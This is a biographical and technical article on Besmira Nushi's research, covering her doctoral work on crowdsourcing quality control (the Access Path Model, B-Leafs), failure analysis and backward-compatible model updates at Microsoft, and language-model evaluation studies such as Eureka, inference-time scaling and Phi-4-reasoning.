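# Besmira Nushi: her career from ETH Zurich to Microsoft Research and Nvidia

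## What did Besmira Nushi study, and what did her doctorate contribute?

Besmira Nushi is a computer scientist from Albania who studies how machine learning systems fail and how to measure those failures. She finished her doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2016 and then went to Microsoft Research, where by December 2019 she was a senior researcher in the Adaptive Systems and Interaction group. In January 2024 she spoke at the Microsoft Research Forum as a principal researcher in the AI Frontiers lab (Nushi, 2024). By December 2025 she was posting on Bluesky about her team's work at Nvidia (Nushi, 2025).

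Nushi's Microsoft Research profile lists a diploma in informatics from the University of Tirana (2007). In the Microsoft Research podcast *Adaptive systems, machine learning and collaborative AI with Dr. Besmira Nushi* (2019), she recalled that half of her fellow students in Albania were women, and that starting out in that environment gave her confidence. Her profile also lists a double master's degree in computer science from RWTH Aachen University in Germany and the University of Trento in Italy (2011), which she completed as an Erasmus Mundus scholar. She spent a year in each country, and the programme covered data mining and human-computer interaction. She then spent five years in the Systems Group at ETH Zurich, with Donald Kossmann as her advisor and Andreas Krause as co-advisor.

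### Why crowd labels are noisy and costly

Most machine learning of the period depended on labels, which are the answers attached to examples, such as "sparrow" for a photograph of a sparrow. A model learns from labelled examples, and researchers score it by comparing its output with labels they held back from training. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models.

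Until about the mid-2000s, experts and trained staff in research labs supplied most labels, which kept quality high but datasets small. Crowdsourcing, or paying many people over the internet to do small tasks, removed the limit on size. The makers of ImageNet, a large image collection, used it to sort 3.2 million images into 5,247 categories. But crowd workers make mistakes, differ in skill, misread unclear instructions and disagree on matters of taste. Requesters therefore put the same question to several people, and each additional answer adds to the cost.

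In her doctoral thesis, *Quality Control and Optimization for Hybrid Crowd-Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Nushi looked for ways to control both the noise and the cost. She contributed a model for combining crowd answers and deciding whom to ask, an algorithm for collecting training data on a budget, and a method for troubleshooting systems with several machine learning components. She developed the troubleshooting method with Microsoft researchers including Eric Horvitz, one of her examiners. The first two contributions use small probabilistic models for questions with a fixed list of possible answers, an approach typical of machine learning at the time.

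### The Access Path Model

The simplest way to combine several answers is a majority vote, which gives every worker the same weight. A more refined method, dating back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, estimates each worker's error rate and gives more weight to reliable workers.

The refined method still assumes that workers err independently. Nushi gives the example of five workers with accuracies between 70% and 90%, three of whom answer no and two yes. If their errors are independent, the probability of "no" is 90%, but that figure is misleading if the three who answered no share a source. Individual error rates are also hard to estimate, because a few workers on open platforms do most of the tasks and the rest do very little.

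Her alternative was to model groups of workers, called access paths. Workers in the same access path are reached in the same way, and their errors may be correlated. They can be grouped by demographics, the source they consult, the design of the task, or the part of a larger task they work on. In the running example, two parents want to know whether raising children bilingually delays their speech. They can ask pediatricians ($20 an answer, 10% error), speech therapists ($15, 15%) or other parents ($10, 25%). Until the 1990s doctors generally agreed that it did, and later studies proved them wrong. Ten pediatricians asked in those years would have given the same wrong answer.

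Nushi, Singla and colleagues (2015), in *Crowd Access Path Optimization*, built the model in three layers. At the top sits the true answer, Y. Below it, each group i has a hidden variable Zᵢ, which can be read as the belief that its members share, and which may be wrong. At the bottom are the individual answers Xᵢⱼ, each a noisy report of the group's belief. The joint probability of a candidate answer y and all the collected answers x is:

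p(y, x) = p(y) × ∏ᵢ ( Σ_z p(z | y) × ∏ⱼ p(xᵢⱼ | z) )

The sum runs over the possible values of the group's belief, which limits overconfidence. As an invented example, suppose yes and no are equally likely at the start, each group's belief is right 80% of the time, and each member reports that belief correctly 90% of the time. The table gives the probability that the true answer is yes after several people have all answered yes.

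| Agreeing answers | All from one group | Each from a different group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 79% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | 80% | 99.5% |

Extra members of the same group only confirm what the group believes, and the group is wrong one time in five, so the probability can never pass 80%. Suppose that five members of one group answer yes, and one member from each of two other groups answers no. A majority vote returns yes, five to two, but under the model there is a 67% probability that the answer is no.

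Nushi and colleagues fitted the model to past tasks with known answers. Each group's belief is hidden, so they used expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating the beliefs from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those beliefs. Because all members of a group share one set of error rates, the model still works when workers are anonymous or take part only once.

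### Deciding whom to ask

The fitted model can also help find the best access plan within a budget, where a plan sets how many people to ask on each path. Always asking the most accurate group wastes money on correlated answers, and splitting the budget equally wastes some of it on groups that know little.

Nushi scored plans by information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the true answer once the responses are in:

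IG(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H stands for entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is one bit when both answers are equally likely and zero when the answer is certain. H(Y | S) is the average entropy left after plan S. With the invented numbers above, the first answer reduces entropy by 0.17 bits. A second answer reduces it by another 0.04 bits if it comes from the same group, or 0.13 if it comes from a new one.

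Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and they suit a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the answer with the highest information gain per unit of cost until nothing more fits the budget. A step-by-step search can miss pairs of answers that are worth much more together than separately, but diminishing returns mean that no such pairs exist.

The thesis states a guarantee for this method. If all answers cost the same, the greedy plan reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the information gain of the best affordable plan. If costs differ, the bound is 1 − 1/e^(1−γ), where γ is the price of the most expensive answer divided by the budget. This is 59% when that answer takes a tenth of the budget, and 39% when it takes half. The experiments are a better reason to trust the method than this guarantee. The bound applies to information gain as measured by the fitted model,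 so it does not guarantee accuracy if the groups are badly drawn. The proof also seems to establish less than the theorem claims. For answers within one group, the appendix compares nested sets of votes, which shows that more votes never hurt, but not that each vote adds less than the one before.

### How well the model worked

Nushi and colleagues tested it on three collections of crowd answers:

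- **Medical questions.** They paid 255 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, to answer 100 questions after reading health forums. The three access paths were forums where doctors answer, forums where patients answer, and general question sites.
- **American football.** A betting competition supplied 1.4 million predictions by 5,930 players. The access paths were players of below-average, average and above-average accuracy on the training data.
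- **Birds.** Workers had given about 7.5 million answers about features visible in photographs, such as a yellow beak. Each feature served as an access path.

The main baselines were majority voting, the method that weights individual workers, and a simpler group model without the hidden layer. Besides accuracy, the team measured negative log-likelihood, a penalty that is heaviest when a model is confident and wrong.

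On the football data, with more than a thousand bets per game, Nushi reports an improvement of 4% to 8% over majority vote, while the other two baselines made no significant gain. On the medical questions, weighting individuals was about as accurate as the Access Path Model with all 30 answers per question, but incurred a sharply higher penalty for misplaced confidence. With fewer answers, it was also less accurate than the model. On the bird data, the model generally did better than workers who judged the species directly, but there was no difference for a bird as distinctive as the yellow-headed blackbird.

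Greedy plans came very close to optimal. For football, with a budget of 40 units, the optimal plan used two answers from the weakest group, four from the middle group and six from the strongest. Under the simpler group model, the whole budget went to the strongest group.

One experiment tested the effect of correlated errors by making a chosen share of the medical answers copy the majority opinion already given on the same access path. Once that share passed 20%, spreading the budget over several paths worked better than spending it all on the doctors' forums. Because the team introduced the copying artificially, the result is evidence of how copying affects a crowd, but much weaker evidence of how often real crowds copy.

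Nushi acknowledges that the task has to recur so that the model can learn from past answers, that treating groups as independent is a simplification because fully independent opinions are rare, and that somebody has to define the groups. In a related master's project, clustering methods could recover hidden groups only when less than 80% of the possible worker-task answers were missing. On real platforms, workers may have given under 2% of the possible answers. Automatic grouping is therefore least reliable on the sparse data that the model was built to handle.

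### B-Leafs: collecting training data on a budget

The Access Path Model depends on past data. In *Learning and Feature Selection under Budget Constraints in Crowdsourcing*, Nushi, Singla and colleagues (2016) studied the earlier stage, when a requester has none. Their example is a camera maker that wants to use customers' ratings of a new product's features, such as menu usability or colour quality, to predict whether it will succeed. The company knows how its past products sold but has no ratings for them. It can afford a limited number of ratings, B, to train a classifier, and wants only a few questions, K, in the final survey.

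Earlier methods treated the two limits separately, often by collecting labels for every feature and then discarding the weak ones. B-Leafs, short for budgeted learning and feature selection, handles both at once:

1. For every feature, keep a probability distribution over how its values relate to the outcome. With few labels the distribution is wide, and it narrows as labels come in.
2. Draw one random set of parameters from these distributions and treat it, for the moment, as the true model.
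3. Under that model, find the feature that adds the most information to the features already selected. Buy one label for it and update the distributions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates for the leading feature are narrow enough, or until the allowance for this search runs out. Then add the feature to the selected set and start the search for the next one.

The random draw, a technique known as Thompson sampling, balances exploring and exploiting. A feature with few labels has a wide distribution, so some draws make it look promising and it gets another label. As evidence accumulates, the draws settle near the average and the money goes to the informative features. Early searches get larger budgets because they do most of the exploring. For noisy crowd labels, the team combined the procedure with the Access Path Model, replacing worker groups with features and collecting answers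 from several workers for each feature.

They compared it with three other methods. RoundRobin spreads labels evenly. BiasedRobin stays with a feature as long as new labels reduce uncertainty about the outcome. TsGreedy also uses Thompson sampling, but picks K features at a time and never checks whether its estimates are reliable. The table shows one run on a breast cancer dataset, with a limit of 100 labels and two features to select.

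| Method | Labels spent on the two selected features | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| RoundRobin | 11 and 11 | 0.10 |
| BiasedRobin | 18 and 18 | 0.11 |
| TsGreedy | 17 and 16 | 0.08 |
| B-Leafs | 45 and 38 | 0.05 |

The best pair of features gives an error of 0.04, but no method found it. B-Leafs and RoundRobin selected the same two features, and their errors differed because B-Leafs had collected far more labels for those features. In another run, on a dataset of nursery school applications with eight features, B-Leafs needed only 200 labels to find the four features that a model trained on all the data would have selected.

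Spreading labels evenly does about as well as B-Leafs when the training budget is large or the classifier may use most of the features. The tests on real crowd data also somewhat favored B-Leafs, because for each bird species Nushi and colleagues offered a list of 20 candidate features that already included the most informative of the dataset's 288. B-Leafs made fewer errors than BiasedRobin in those tests, though with a high budget every method except TsGreedy performed about equally.

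B-Leafs could still choose the wrong features when simulated workers consistently mistook one value for another, and better estimates of those features would not have corrected the choice. If the workers instead picked wrong values at random, the Access Path Model could recover even from very high error rates, because it learned to invert the labels.

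## What did she work on in Microsoft's Adaptive Systems and Interaction group?

Nushi first came to Microsoft for a three-month summer internship during her doctorate. In her thesis, she thanked two researchers there, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz, for mentoring her and for working with her afterwards. When the host of the Microsoft Research podcast asked her in 2019 how she got from Switzerland to Redmond, where Microsoft is based, she cited the internship. She said she had liked the group and was still working with the same people. She did not give the year of the internship in either account.

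According to her Microsoft Research profile, she worked on failure analysis and on collaboration between people and AI systems. Failure analysis means finding out when, where and why a machine learning system makes errors.

### Finding the component to fix

The internship led to the last part of her thesis, a method for troubleshooting systems that chain several machine learning models together. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tried it on a system that writes captions for photographs. The system had three components:

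1. The Visual Detector lists words that seem to fit the photo, each with a score, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
2. The Language Model turns the list into 500 likely sentences without access to the photo. It used statistics about sequences of up to four words, and was far simpler than the systems now known as language models.
3. The Caption Reranker compares the sentences with the photo and picks the best match.

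It is often hard to tell which component caused an error in a caption. The system captioned one photo, which had no blender in it, "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The Detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the Language Model had built an unlikely sentence around the word, and the Reranker had moved that sentence from 108th place to first.

The team had crowd workers stand in for a better component. Workers rated the captions of 1,000 photos, then corrected one component's output. The team fed the corrections back into the system, reran the later components, and had workers rate the new captions. For the Detector, workers added and removed objects and activities. For the Language Model, they marked sentences that made no sense or were not fluent, and for the Reranker they chose up to three captions from its top ten.

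| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain | Cost of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | – |
| Visual Detector | 68.0% | 18% | $450 |
| Language Model | 59.3% | 3% | $900 |
| Caption Reranker | 73.6% | 27% | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% | $1,600 |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the Detector would help more than improving the Reranker. The Language Model corrections cost the most and helped the least, because most badly worded captions had other problems too.

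Fixing one component can also make the final caption worse, since later components may handle the corrected input badly. For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the Detector wrongly listed "computer", and the caption described a teddy bear on top of a computer. After workers removed the word, the Language Model gave a low probability to a bear wearing glasses, so the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, which was less accurate.

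The same thing happened on a larger scale with activities. Correcting only the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1%, more than correcting both did. Of the photos that started with a satisfactory caption, only 83% still had one after all the Detector corrections. Some of that drop may be noise, because the team selected these photos by their first ratings and workers often disagree about captions.

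These gains are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction, because the workers simulated nearly perfect components that engineers may not be able to build. The method does not estimate what building those components would cost, and it works only when people can read and correct what passes between them. Even with every correction, 13.1% of the captions remained unsatisfactory. Some were for photos of unusual scenes or objects outside the vocabulary, such as a guitar, and others were for photos that could be described in so many ways that workers disagreed.

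The study also gave Nushi a reason to distrust automatic scores. BLEU-4, a common measure, counts the four-word sequences that a caption shares with captions written by people. Correcting everything in the system, rather than only the Reranker, lowered the BLEU-4 score slightly, from 0.320 to 0.315, but raised the share of captions that workers found satisfactory by 13 percentage points.

### What an average hides

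On the podcast, Nushi used gender-recognition software to explain why a single accuracy figure is not enough. Her group had found that models trained only on photos of celebrities made far more errors on women who had short hair, wore no eye makeup and were not smiling. She said she would never have thought to look for that combination. Such errors may hardly show in an average. If these women made up 2% of the test photos and the model was wrong about half of them, the errors would lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

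Her remedy was disaggregated evaluation, or reporting a model's performance separately for parts of the data. It is hard to know which parts to look at. In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) introduced Pandora, a method that searches for these parts, and tested it on the captioning system and the 1,000 photos from the earlier study.

Pandora first groups the photos by the objects in them. For each group, it then trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that predicts whether a caption will be satisfactory. The questions can be about the content of the photo or the state of the components, such as the Detector's confidence. The answers can come from crowd workers or the system's own data.

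Results varied widely around the average of 57.8%. All the captions in a group of vegetable photos were satisfactory, compared with 58.6% for kitchens and 45.5% for a group that mostly showed men with phones, ties or hats. These figures are rough because the 1,000 photos were split into 30 groups, an average of about 33 each.

The trees also revealed specific faults. In kitchen photos, captions tended to fail when someone was standing, because people preferred a more specific word such as "cooking". When the Detector associated a photo with baseball but also listed a kite, the caption was usually wrong. "Cat" ranked among the most informative signals. The Detector had listed it for 20% of all photos, but only 3.8% contained a cat.

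A single tree using the content of all the photos predicted success or failure correctly 59.7% of the time, hardly better than always guessing "satisfactory". Separate trees for each group reached 75.6%, but some of that improvement came from the grouping itself. For the train photos, 77.4% of captions were satisfactory and the tree was right 77.5% of the time, so it added almost nothing. For the snowboarding photos, the tree was right 95% of the time, compared with 75% for always guessing "satisfactory".

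Trees built from the system's own data did at least as well overall as those built from crowd labels. This matters because a running system has no crowd to consult, but it could use its own confidence scores to warn people about likely failures.

Pandora can only find failures in the data it receives. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) proposed collecting reports of failures from people. It called Pandora effective but noted that Pandora depends on the clustering algorithm to find meaningful groups. Reports from people are better at finding failures missing from the test set, while Pandora takes less manual work.

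### From research to the Error Analysis tool

By the end of 2019, Nushi and Kamar were leading development of a tool called Error Terrain Analysis, with many people from Microsoft's Ethics and Society team. The name comes from her picture of errors as a landscape, flat where examples are easy and hilly where the error rate varies. To use the tool, engineers had to save the model's result on every example instead of only the final average.

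Microsoft released the tool as open-source software in February 2021 under the name Error Analysis. According to Microsoft's *Enabling responsible AI development with new open source capabilities* (2021), it began as a research project in 2018, and in 2019 the team worked with the company's Mixed Reality group to make it part of Microsoft's internal AI infrastructure. In her post on the release, *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis* (2021), Nushi named herself, Kamar and Horvitz as leaders of the research and credited the Mixed Reality group with years of engineering on the internal version. A team in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's cloud service for building models, also worked on the tool.

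Users can look for errors in two ways. If they already suspect certain features, they can pick one or two and see the error rate for each combination of values on a heatmap. Otherwise, a decision tree divides the test data into groups with unusually high or low error rates. For each group, it shows the error rate, the number of examples, and the share of all the model's errors that fall in it. That share helps users set priorities, because a group with a high error rate can still account for few of the errors.

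Nushi demonstrated the tool on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model was wrong for 23.65% of people overall, but for married people with more than 12 years of education and capital gains above $4,401, it was wrong 96.77% of the time. The tool's charts showed a possible reason. The data had fewer people with that much education, and unlike the rest, most of them earned over $50,000. The model had only three decision trees, so these figures illustrate how the tool works and are not typical of income prediction.

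The tree can divide people only by features in the dataset, so it would not have found the women with short hair unless somebody had recorded hair length. Microsoft later combined Error Analysis with tools for fairness, interpretability and causal analysis in its Responsible AI Dashboard.

### When a better model makes a worse team

The second line of work concerned people who make decisions with advice from a model. They learn from experience when to trust the model, but an update can make what they have learned wrong. Gagan Bansal, then a graduate student at the University of Washington, was the first author of this research. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues presented it at a major AI conference in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and in a shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Kamar and Horvitz were co-authors of both.

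In their example, a doctor uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know about these errors and may follow the bad advice.

Bansal and colleagues borrowed the idea of backward compatibility from software engineering, where an update is compatible if older programs still work with it. They measured the compatibility of a new model h₂ with an old model h₁ as:

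C(h₁, h₂) = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model gets right

Suppose the doctor sees 100 patients, and the old model is right about 95 of them and the new one about 98. If the new model's two errors are among the five patients the old model also got wrong, compatibility is 95/95, or 100%. If both are elderly patients the old model got right, it is 93/95, or about 98%. The score is still high because it treats all new errors alike, even though these may be the patients whose predictions the doctor no longer checks. The team also defined a local form of compatibility, which counts only the cases where a particular user trusts the model, but a developer with many users will rarely know when each of them trusts the model.

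To test the effect on people, the team built a game in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk decided whether objects were defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer. Players could accept it, earning 4 cents if Marvin was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no gain. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting earned nothing on average. Players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

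The game lasted 150 rounds. Halfway through, the team raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some players got a compatible update, after which Marvin might fail only on small blue squares, for example. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. The compatible update improved players' results. Players who got the incompatible update did worse than those whose Marvin had not changed, even though their Marvin was more accurate, because they had to learn its errors again.

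The payoffs contributed a lot to this. A player who always knew when Marvin was wrong would earn 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, that player could therefore gain at most 15 cents from the update, less than the penalty for accepting one new error. The team chose the high penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions. Where errors do little harm or the gain in accuracy is large, an incompatible update could still be worthwhile.

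Standard training does little to prevent the problem. The team trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000 for each of three tasks, which were predicting reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. The second model always performed better overall, but its compatibility, the share of the first model's correct predictions that it also got right, ranged from only 40% to 76%. Going from 200 to 5,000 examples is a bigger jump than many real updates, so these scores may overstate how incompatible a typical update is.

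The proposed remedy was to change the loss, the penalty for errors that a model learns to reduce during training:

new loss = L + λ × D

L is the ordinary loss. D is the same loss counted only on examples that the old model got right, so it adds a penalty for new errors, and the developer sets the size of that penalty with λ. At first, raising λ made the models more compatible with little drop in performance, but further increases in compatibility lowered performance noticeably more.

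*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) qualified this result by showing that the tradeoff depends on the user. It adapted the training penalty to each user's history. One experiment treated household roles in a dataset, such as "wife" or "unmarried", as users. Picking the best method for each improved the tradeoff by about 4% to 60%, though some methods made it worse for some users.

Nushi and her colleagues also released an open-source tool, BackwardCompatibilityML, for training updates that introduce fewer new errors.

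### Her views in 2019

In the podcast, Nushi drew on both lines of work to argue that developers had been optimising AI as if it would work alone, when people would often make the final decision. She said a model meant for a team should also have errors that its user can predict. Developers could look for this when choosing between trained models, or build it into the training objective, as Bansal and colleagues had done. She thought it best to do both. She compared the situation with personal computers in the 1980s, which succeeded partly because human-computer interaction researchers made them understandable to ordinary people.

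She acknowledged that developers could not yet reliably promise users how a system would perform. She wanted them to publish detailed breakdowns of performance, so users might learn that a system was 90% accurate for one group but only 50% accurate for people standing in a certain pose, and should not be used in that case. She thought the field could make real progress on this within five years if it put enough effort into evaluation and debugging tools.

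Asked what kept her up at night, she said she worried about building things that were "isolated from the world and maybe not safe". She thought researchers were responsible for making technology that people can rely on, and that buyers should have to declare what they intend to use an AI product for, and why.

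## What did she do in Microsoft's AI Frontiers lab?

AI Frontiers was a Microsoft Research lab that worked on large AI models and on agents, which are programs that use such models to carry out tasks. It opened in October 2023, according to Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* page. Ece Kamar, who had mentored Nushi during her internship, directed the lab. John Langford wrote in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026) that it had about 50 people. Microsoft moved the lab into another division, Microsoft AI, in September 2026, after Nushi had left.

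An event's *Invited Speakers* page still listed Nushi in the Adaptive Systems and Interaction group in 2021. By January 2024 she was speaking publicly as a principal researcher in AI Frontiers, so she joined within the lab's first four months. Her Microsoft Research profile describes her as a researcher there and doesn't name any team she led. The 2025 technical report on Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, describes her role most clearly, listing her under evaluation and analysis.

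During this period, Nushi worked with Kamar and others on *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), a study that looked for signs of error inside language models. *Attention Satisfies* treats a factual question as a set of constraints. For example, a request for a 1960s novel by a certain author has one constraint on the author and one on the date. The team measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it generates the next. In Llama-2 models of three sizes, answers tended to be correct when the model gave more attention to the words that stated the constraints. The team used this pattern to predict errors, some before the model had finished answering. The method needs access to a model's internal workings, which users of most commercial models do not have.

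### Eureka: comparing models without a single ranking

By 2024, developers were publishing benchmark scores with their new models, and public leaderboards ranked the models. *Eureka* (Balachandran, Chen et al., 2024) argued that these comparisons had become uninformative. Several models had passed 85% on the same popular benchmarks, and new releases often scored only one or two percentage points higher. A single score also hides failures on particular kinds of question, a problem Nushi had worked on with Error Analysis. Averaging a model's rank over very different tests does not help, because the resulting order is unstable.

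Nushi was one of five contact authors. The team reported scores for each ability separately and broke them down by type of question. To leave room for differences between the models, they mostly chose benchmarks on which at least half the models scored below 80%, either overall or in some important condition.

Eureka is also open-source software for running evaluations. It builds each test from five reusable components:

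1. **Prompt processing** loads the questions and puts them into a template.
2. **Inference** sends the prompts to a model and collects its responses.
3. **Data processing** extracts the answer from each response, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question.
4. **Data join** matches the answers with the correct ones.
5. **Evaluation reporting** scores each answer and calculates averages for the groups of interest.

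A test can use the same component more than once. For example, to check whether a model produces toxic text, Eureka runs inference on that model and then on a second model that judges the text. Every component saves its output, and the software records the settings, so other researchers can trace a score back to individual responses. Small changes in the prompt or settings can alter a score considerably.

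The team tested 12 models from six families, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. The image tests covered geometry, object recognition, college-level questions, maps and mazes. The language tests covered following instructions, reasoning over long texts, retrieving facts and handling toxic language.

No model was best at everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate at working out which of several overlapping shapes lay on top (50.7%), but Gemini 1.5 Pro was better at ordering towers by height (32.0%), though that test had only 100 images. Gemini was also best at recognising objects, and GPT-4o at locating them. Most models did better when a map or maze was described in words than when it was shown in a picture. All the language models did poorly when asked to list from memory books that met given conditions. Fewer than 55% of the books they listed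 met the conditions, and they found fewer than 25% of the books that did.

The models could also give different answers to the same question. The team ran identical prompts three times with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. On a sample of 150 college-level picture questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's results differed between runs for 26% of the questions, compared with 1.3% for GPT-4o. On 150 instruction-following tasks, Gemini's results differed for 14%, although its average score hardly changed. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 2407 gave the same results every time on those tasks.

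Eureka also examined how model updates introduce new errors, a problem Nushi had studied before. Moving from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o raised accuracy on the picture questions by only 0.4 percentage points, because gains and losses on individual questions almost cancelled out. Some of the losses were probably not due to the update, because GPT-4 Turbo's results differed between identical runs for 10.7% of the questions in the sample of 150.

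Newer models have long since replaced all 12. Eureka's tests were only in English and did not include mathematics or planning, which became central to the team's next study.

### Does more computation produce better answers?

Nushi and 10 others co-wrote *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Inference-time scaling means spending more computation when a model answers. One form is the reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Most of the evidence that inference-time scaling works came from mathematics, and the paper tested how far it extended to other problems.

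They compared four conventional models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with five reasoning models (o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking). The eight benchmarks were:

- **AIME**, a US mathematics competition for school students, with 30 problems from 2025 and 933 from earlier years
- **Omni-MATH**, more than 4,000 problems at the level of mathematical olympiads
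- **GPQA**, 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry
- **BA-Calendar**, finding a meeting time that satisfies everyone's constraints
- **3SAT**, setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds
- **TSP**, the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of points
- **Maze**, answering questions about routes and positions in a maze
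- **SpatialMap**, working out where objects are from statements such as "A is southeast of B"

The team created the 3SAT and TSP benchmarks for the study. A program generates the problems and computes their exact solutions, so researchers can produce new problems if models memorise the old ones.

Each model attempted every problem five times. The team calculated the average score, the majority-vote result, and the worst and best of the five attempts. The best-of-five score counts a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, so it shows what the model could achieve with a perfect checker to pick out the right answer.

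They also tested repeated attempts with feedback. When the model got an answer wrong, a second copy of it was shown the correct answer and commented on the mistake without revealing the solution, and the first copy tried again. In ordinary use nobody has the correct answer, so this test also measures potential more than everyday performance.

The table shows the highest average accuracy in each group.

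| Benchmark | Best conventional model | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 26.7% | o3-mini, 78.0% |
| Omni-MATH | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 47.8% | DeepSeek R1, 85.0% |
| GPQA | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 62.8% | o3-mini, 77.7% |
| BA-Calendar | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50.5% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 88.5% |
| 3SAT | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 25.4% | o3-mini, 96.1% |
| TSP | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 20.5% | o3-mini, 56.4% |
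| Maze | Llama 3.1 405B, 56.5% | o1 and o3-mini, 80.0% |
| SpatialMap | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 77.2% | o1, 83.8% |

The largest gain was on 3SAT, so the benefits extended beyond mathematics, but they were uneven. On Maze, DeepSeek R1 (47.5%) and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking (49.2%) did worse than Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model. Results also varied within mathematics, where o3-mini was 22 points ahead of R1 on AIME 2025 but 10 points behind it on Omni-MATH. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models in the two groups may also differ in size and training data.

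Accuracy fell as problems became harder, even for the best models. The traveling salesman problems ranged from 6 points, with 60 possible round trips, to 13 points, with about 240 million. On the harder problems, the models' reasoning stopped getting longer and accuracy kept dropping. All the reasoning models scored above 90% on the physics questions in GPQA, but they did worse on biology and chemistry despite writing more.

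Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers usually pay by the token, so longer answers usually cost more. *Eureka Inference-Time Scaling Insights*, a summary by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues for Microsoft's research blog, reported that R1 and o3-mini were on average less accurate on GPQA when their answers were longer. Hard questions probably lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, so this does not prove that extra reasoning caused the errors. The team suggested that length can be a sign that a model is struggling.

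Comparing different models gave a similar result. R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other on AIME 2025, although one used several times as many tokens as the other. The original report lists R1 as the heavier user, with at least five times as many tokens, but the updated blog post lists Claude, with at least 2.5 times as many.

The number of tokens also changed when the same model was asked the same question again, even if it answered correctly every time. For almost all the reasoning models, this could make the cost vary by up to 40%, so a developer who knows the price per token may still be unable to predict the bill.

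Every model scored higher when the team counted the best of five attempts. On 3SAT, GPT-4o rose from 13.0% to 35.1%, still far below o3-mini's average of 96.1%. On GPQA, it rose from 48.1% to 74.2%, within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average. Balachandran and colleagues took the GPQA result as a sign that a conventional model could nearly catch up if it learned to pick its best answer.

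The GPQA result is weaker evidence than it looks, because each question has four options and five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. The 3SAT result is more useful because guessing rarely helps and a simple program can check whether a proposed solution works. A developer could therefore achieve the best-of-five score on 3SAT in practice, but picking out the correct GPQA answer would require someone who knows the science.

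The team ran up to 256 attempts per problem in some experiments. Conventional models came close to the reasoning models on some tasks, but gained less on the hardest ones. Feedback helped o1 more than it helped GPT-4o. On traveling salesman problems with 13 points, o1 improved much faster than GPT-4o over repeated attempts, and faster still when it received comments on its errors.

The models were also unreliable across repeated runs. A model's worst-of-five score was typically 10 to 20 points below its average, which matters to anyone who asks a question only once.

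Newer models have replaced all nine, so the scores describe the state of the field in early 2025. Some of the findings were soon tested further on a model from Nushi's own lab.

### Phi-4-reasoning and the evaluation logs

Nushi worked on the evaluation of Phi-4-reasoning, a small Microsoft reasoning model, in a project led by Ahmed Awadallah. The model has 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training, while DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft built and tested Phi-4-reasoning.

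The team started from Phi-4, a conventional model, and chose questions near the limit of its ability. They trained it on more than 1.4 million prompts with step-by-step answers written by o3-mini. For a second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, they added a short phase of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems, rewarding the model mainly for correct answers.

| Model | AIME 2025 | Omni-MATH | GPQA |
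|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 63.1% | 76.6% | 67.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 78.0% | 81.9% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.4% | 85.0% | 73.0% |

Both versions also beat the original Phi-4 by 30 to 60 points on 3SAT, TSP and calendar planning, none of which the training had targeted. This is better evidence that reasoning skills carry over than the earlier comparison between unrelated models, because both versions were built from Phi-4. The results also supported the finding about length, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote answers about 1.5 times as long as Phi-4-reasoning's but was no more accurate overall on calendar planning, 3SAT, Maze and SpatialMap.

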